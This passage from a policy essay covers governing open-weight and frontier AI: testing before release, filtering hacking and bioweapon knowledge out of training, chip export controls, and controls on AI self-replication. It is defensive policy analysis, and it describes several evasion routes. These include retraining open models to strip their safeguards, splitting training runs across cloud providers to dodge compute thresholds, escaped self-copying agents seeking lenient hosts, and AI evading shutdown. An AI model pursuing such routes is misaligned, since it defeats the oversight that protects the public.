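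Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually give the weights of some models only to verified users, for approved purposes. An approved hospital would no longer depend on its supplier. The difficulty is theft, because one leak is as irreversible as publication. If each user had a 0.5 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10 per cent with 20 users and over 99 per cent with a thousand.

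Supporters of open models worry more that capable models won't be released. American laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it on the condition that they publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute accepts that the range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

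### Testing before release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government, rather than developers, the final say over releasing frontier models, much as regulators can ground aircraft. Independent testers, either a government agency or private bodies authorised by the government, would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release.

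In July, Amodei applied the idea to both open and closed models in a statement Anthropic published during the dispute over Chinese models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do little to stop terrorists, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate American businesses. Testing only American developers' models would have the same weakness, because anyone could still download an untested Chinese one. Amodei therefore wanted China to take part, and thought it might agree to limited cooperation because AI-made biological weapons would threaten it too.

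An open model needs a harsher test than a closed one, which testers can examine with its filters on. Testers of an open model have to assume that strangers will remove its safeguards and retrain it, as OpenAI assumed with gpt-oss. Mistakes are also more serious, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. If a test catches 95 per cent of dangerous models and developers submit 20 dangerous models over several years, one will pass on average.

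Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* objects that testing, chip controls and limits on distillation all favour whoever already owns the computing power. Fixed costs do favour big companies. A $10 million test would be about 0.1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but it would use up the whole budget of many start-ups. Amodei's answer in July was to exempt less capable models entirely. That helps most start-ups, but not a small company that builds a very capable model cheaply, and that kind of company is the most likely to threaten the leaders.

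*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei returned to the objection in August. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the advantage of scale, not regulation, and said open weights merely shift power to whoever has the most chips. He also said that institutions such as courts can decentralise power, and supported a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and is largely run and funded by their industry.

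This is a reasonable defence of testing but a weaker defence of the limits on distillation. Distillation can help a start-up with few chips catch up, but a company that already leads needs it much less. Amodei's point about courts also applies to the testers. A government that could block any model could spare its friends and punish its critics, so his June plan would limit that power to the four named dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

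Testing a model before release does not cover what the company does with it before then. A laboratory could use an unreleased AI to build its successor, or to help its executives seize power. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) therefore proposed in November that the law also cover development inside companies. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally. The authorities could block training if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

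### Removing dangerous knowledge

If a developer could remove a model's most dangerous abilities before publishing it, how many people had the model would matter much less. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most prominent attempt at this so far. Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising during training, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both for the open version but kept ordinary programming.

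Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, together with the source code and a short hint. To succeed, the model had to gain the ability to run any code it chose. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the published version solved 81.0 per cent.

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but how much that hinders an attacker depends on the attack. If an attacker has three flaws to try and needs only one to work, the chance of success is over 99 per cent with either version. If an attack needs ten steps to succeed in a row, the chance falls from 37 to 12 per cent. These calculations assume the steps are independent and as hard as Moonshot's tasks. Even after the removal, the model is better at this kind of work than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

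Raschka's comparison of open and closed models includes the published version but measures general ability rather than hacking. The joint British and American tests covered only Kimi K3 and used different tasks, so they do not show how far Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind the closed models.

The removal may not last, because someone who has a copy of the model can retrain it. Developers have also tried "unlearning", which means training a finished model further to remove something it has learned. Critics have found such methods either easy to get round or harmful to useful abilities, according to Özcan and colleagues, who think it is too early to give up on them.

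Leaving the material out from the start seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had, and their other abilities did not suffer. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, so an agent with a search engine might find much of what its developer had left out.

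Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. A programming assistant has little use for instructions on growing viruses, but finding flaws in a program takes many of the same skills as writing the program. Someone with enough chips could also have a filtered model practise hacking, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, until it recovered the ability. If the filtering does work, it also deprives defenders of help finding flaws in their own software.

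Anthropic mentions its research with the company AE Studio on training models in modules as another promising approach. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. The United States could then share the safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This plan would make safer models easier to find, but a terrorist could still choose a less safe one.

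### Controlling chips and large training runs

Chips are easier to control than weights, because nobody can download them. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against smuggling, and cut off Chinese customers who rent American data centres remotely. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Export controls would also slow the development of open models beyond the reach of American law. InfoCom also reports his argument that a secure lead over China would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully.

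Export controls limit which countries can train frontier models. Governments could also require permission for any large training run, wherever it took place. This would address runaway self-improvement and the race between developers, while people could still run and adapt existing models.

A threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose a government requires permission for runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, a developer could reach the same ability with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The government would have to either keep lowering the threshold, and so regulate more people, or accept that the ability would spread. Even if it accepted this, the threshold would still give defenders three years to prepare.

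Developers can also evade a threshold by dividing a run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a small job. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and warn that training methods that need little communication between computers make it easier. Cloud companies could look for groups of computers that exchange data in telltale patterns, but they would have to share information, and a developer could disguise the pattern by varying when the computers communicate. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful, since the new methods do not reduce the number of chips that training needs. They suggest extending the controls to the chips' fast memory and to the equipment that connects chips inside a server.

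Chip controls do little about finished models that run on hardware people already own, and they give great power to whoever grants permission. To reduce the second problem, a government could limit the largest projects as well as the smallest, for example by capping the share of the world's advanced chips that any one company may use. The proposals from Anthropic and its critics focus on who may cross the lower limit, but an upper limit would do more to prevent a single project from overpowering everyone else.

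### A few projects that check one another, or one with divided authority

With only a handful of frontier projects, inspectors can visit them all. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, as some banks do for their regulators. The evaluators would examine both the training process and the finished models, and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

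This would preserve several rivals, each capable enough to check the others' work. It would address careless development and secret loyalties better than a single project would, if the evaluators are independent. The owners could still go to war with each other, and avoiding that would depend on deterrence and trust. Amodei's wish to cooperate with China on safety while denying it chips could strain that trust, because Chinese leaders may suspect that a proposal to slow down is meant to keep them behind. Hedlin similarly argues that China might see a US proposal to limit open models as an attack on its industry if the United States had no open models capable enough for the limits to apply.

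A shared project would remove the race among its members. Petropoulos and Reddel, two of the researchers who proposed tiered release of weights, work on plans for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European countries fund together. CERN publishes its discoveries, but a project that built strong AI might have to keep its most important ones secret. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a closer match in its voting rules. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes, but major decisions also needed support from other members.

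Suppose five countries run a project together. Each has a 10 per cent chance of supporting an attempt to misuse the AI, and an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real danger in time:

| Votes needed | Chance that misuse goes ahead | Chance that the members stop a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 per cent | 99.97 per cent |
| 3 | 0.9 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 5 | 0.001 per cent | 33 per cent |

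The safest rule is to require many votes to start something and few to stop it. Engineers could enforce part of this rule by encrypting the model's weights and splitting the key so that no member could unlock them alone. But if approval had to be unanimous and each of five members had a 90 per cent chance of approving a good proposal, only 59 per cent of good proposals would pass. Any member could also stop the project to extract a concession.

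The figures are invented and assume that the members judge independently. If all five relied on the same AI adviser, a hidden loyalty in that adviser could corrupt every vote. A government with all the chips on its territory could also seize them and try to force the other members to hand over their parts of the key. Spreading the data centres among the members would make such a seizure less rewarding.

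The hardest part of setting up international control of AI may be persuading the leading country to join. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work. The plan failed because the Soviet Union would not accept inspections while the Americans kept their bombs, and the Americans would not give up their bombs before the inspections were working. A country ahead in AI would face the same choice, and the other members would have the same reason to doubt its promises.

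### Controlling only how AIs reproduce

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in a PNAS paper that AIs could evolve outside human control, and they want people to keep control of AI reproduction. Under a narrow version of this idea, anyone could own, use and modify a model, but no agent could start new copies of itself or train a successor without human approval. Hosts would refuse to run agents without a registered owner, and developers would not release agents built to copy themselves. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing such agents.

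The rule could work even if some hosts ignored it. If an escaped agent would normally start three new copies, and hosts with more than two-thirds of the world's computing capacity refused to run any of them, each agent would make fewer than one copy on average and the lineage would die out. Vaccination stops an epidemic in the same way. But the calculation fails if agents learn to seek out lenient hosts. Hosts would also need to detect agents that used a stolen identity.

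Such a rule would interfere little with a hospital or a hobbyist, so it appeals to people who want wide access. It would do almost nothing about terrorists, coups or wars, because the AIs involved would be obeying their owners. It would also need to define approval. A company that lets an agent start another thousand copies whenever demand rises has approved each copy only in the loosest sense, and competition would push companies towards giving that kind of permission.

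### Watching for dangerous work

In his essay on the vulnerable world, Bostrom considered a more drastic remedy, in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones. AI would examine the recordings and alert a human officer to anything suspicious, and the system would hide faces and names unless an investigation needed them. Bostrom offered this to illustrate what an extreme case might require, and stressed that a tyrant could use such a system.

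Worldwide surveillance would let many people possess dangerous technology by making it hard to use in secret. But it would raise a huge number of false alarms. If 1,000 of the world's eight billion people were preparing an attack, a system that judged 99.9 per cent of people correctly would still flag about eight million innocent people, or 8,000 for every real attacker. Whoever ran the system would also have the sort of control over everyone else that decentralisation is meant to prevent.

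Narrower monitoring can avoid much of this. A sniffer dog reveals whether a suitcase contains explosives, but nothing else about its contents. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, and SecureDNA, a free screening system, does this while keeping the order encrypted. Özcan and colleagues want more rigorous screening of this kind as AI spreads expert knowledge. The screening takes place at the point where a plan on a computer becomes a physical organism, and it works whichever AI the customer used.

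Inspectors could monitor training in a similar way. Under a scheme Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, each advanced chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the weights. The developer would keep a full record of the training run. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, check that they matched the record, and repeat short parts of the training to confirm that the record was honest. A country could show that it had obeyed a limit on training without publishing its model.

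These methods protect privacy only if their operators cannot quietly widen the search. Operators could add sequences used in harmless research to a list of dangerous DNA, or alter a chip that reports forbidden training to report political dissent. Several independent bodies could guard against this by sharing control of the list and the chips' software. A determined group might still evade detection by making its own DNA or using older chips that record nothing.

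### Banning superintelligence

A ban would spread today's AI but let nobody build something far stronger. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. According to their summary, it would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems and oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

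The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A ban using this definition would therefore seem to forbid strong AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability. The words about easy modification matter especially for open models, because their publishers cannot control what others do with them.

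Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Amodei considers a pause or ban both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the AI first. To address that risk, the bill would make a worldwide ban the aim of American foreign policy, supported by export controls. The ban would need the same inspections as any other limit on training, and countries would be more tempted to cheat, because one that secretly built the only superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage.

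Casar says the bill is aimed at recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A ban on that alone would leave more of the industry untouched, but lawmakers would have to decide where self-improvement begins, since AI already does part of the research. If they banned only research without any human involvement, developers could easily comply by having someone approve decisions they barely understood.

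Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes Amodei's proposal to slow the process instead, by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations of models a year, however fast the AI did its research. If a generation now takes six months, the wait would lengthen it by a third, but if self-improvement cut that to a week, the wait would make progress almost ten times slower. The rule would therefore slow development most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when people most need time.

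Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which would still allow up to 26 generations a year. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Some AI safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. A company could keep improving the tools and supporting code around an existing model while it waited, and a single generation could bring a very large jump in ability.

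### The law in late 2026

American policy mostly encourages open models. Two Commerce Department agencies have concluded that the risks of open models do not justify restrictions, according to Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, an article by investors at Andreessen Horowitz, which backs open-source companies. The government's AI Action Plan also promotes open models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the process as voluntary.

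In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company's retreat from a voluntary promise could endanger the public. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules.

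The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, advanced in Congress on 1 September. It would promote American open models and require the government to regularly announce any risks of using models from foreign adversaries, but it would not ban Chinese models. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. A model's country of origin matters less for defence against misuse than whether anyone has tested it, and warnings will not deter people who want a dangerous model.

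The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass some AI legislation even if the White House resists. But Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", having just ordered his government to call AI in general "super intelligence".

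States have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. These laws do not forbid open weights. California's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of that many operations, so a capable open model from an efficient developer can fall outside the law.

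The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, even if the weights are open. Less powerful open models are exempt from some paperwork. Kimi K2.5 would fall just below this threshold too, but regulators can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities. They can fine a developer or restrict a model's sale, but they cannot recall its weights.

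China may set the most important rule for open models, because most of the capable ones are Chinese. The Indian Express reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The draft was still open for public comment. If China treats publishing a model's weights as an export, the rules could stop the release of models like GLM-5.3. Otherwise, they may restrict sales of specialised hacking tools while anyone abroad can still download a general model that can do the same things.
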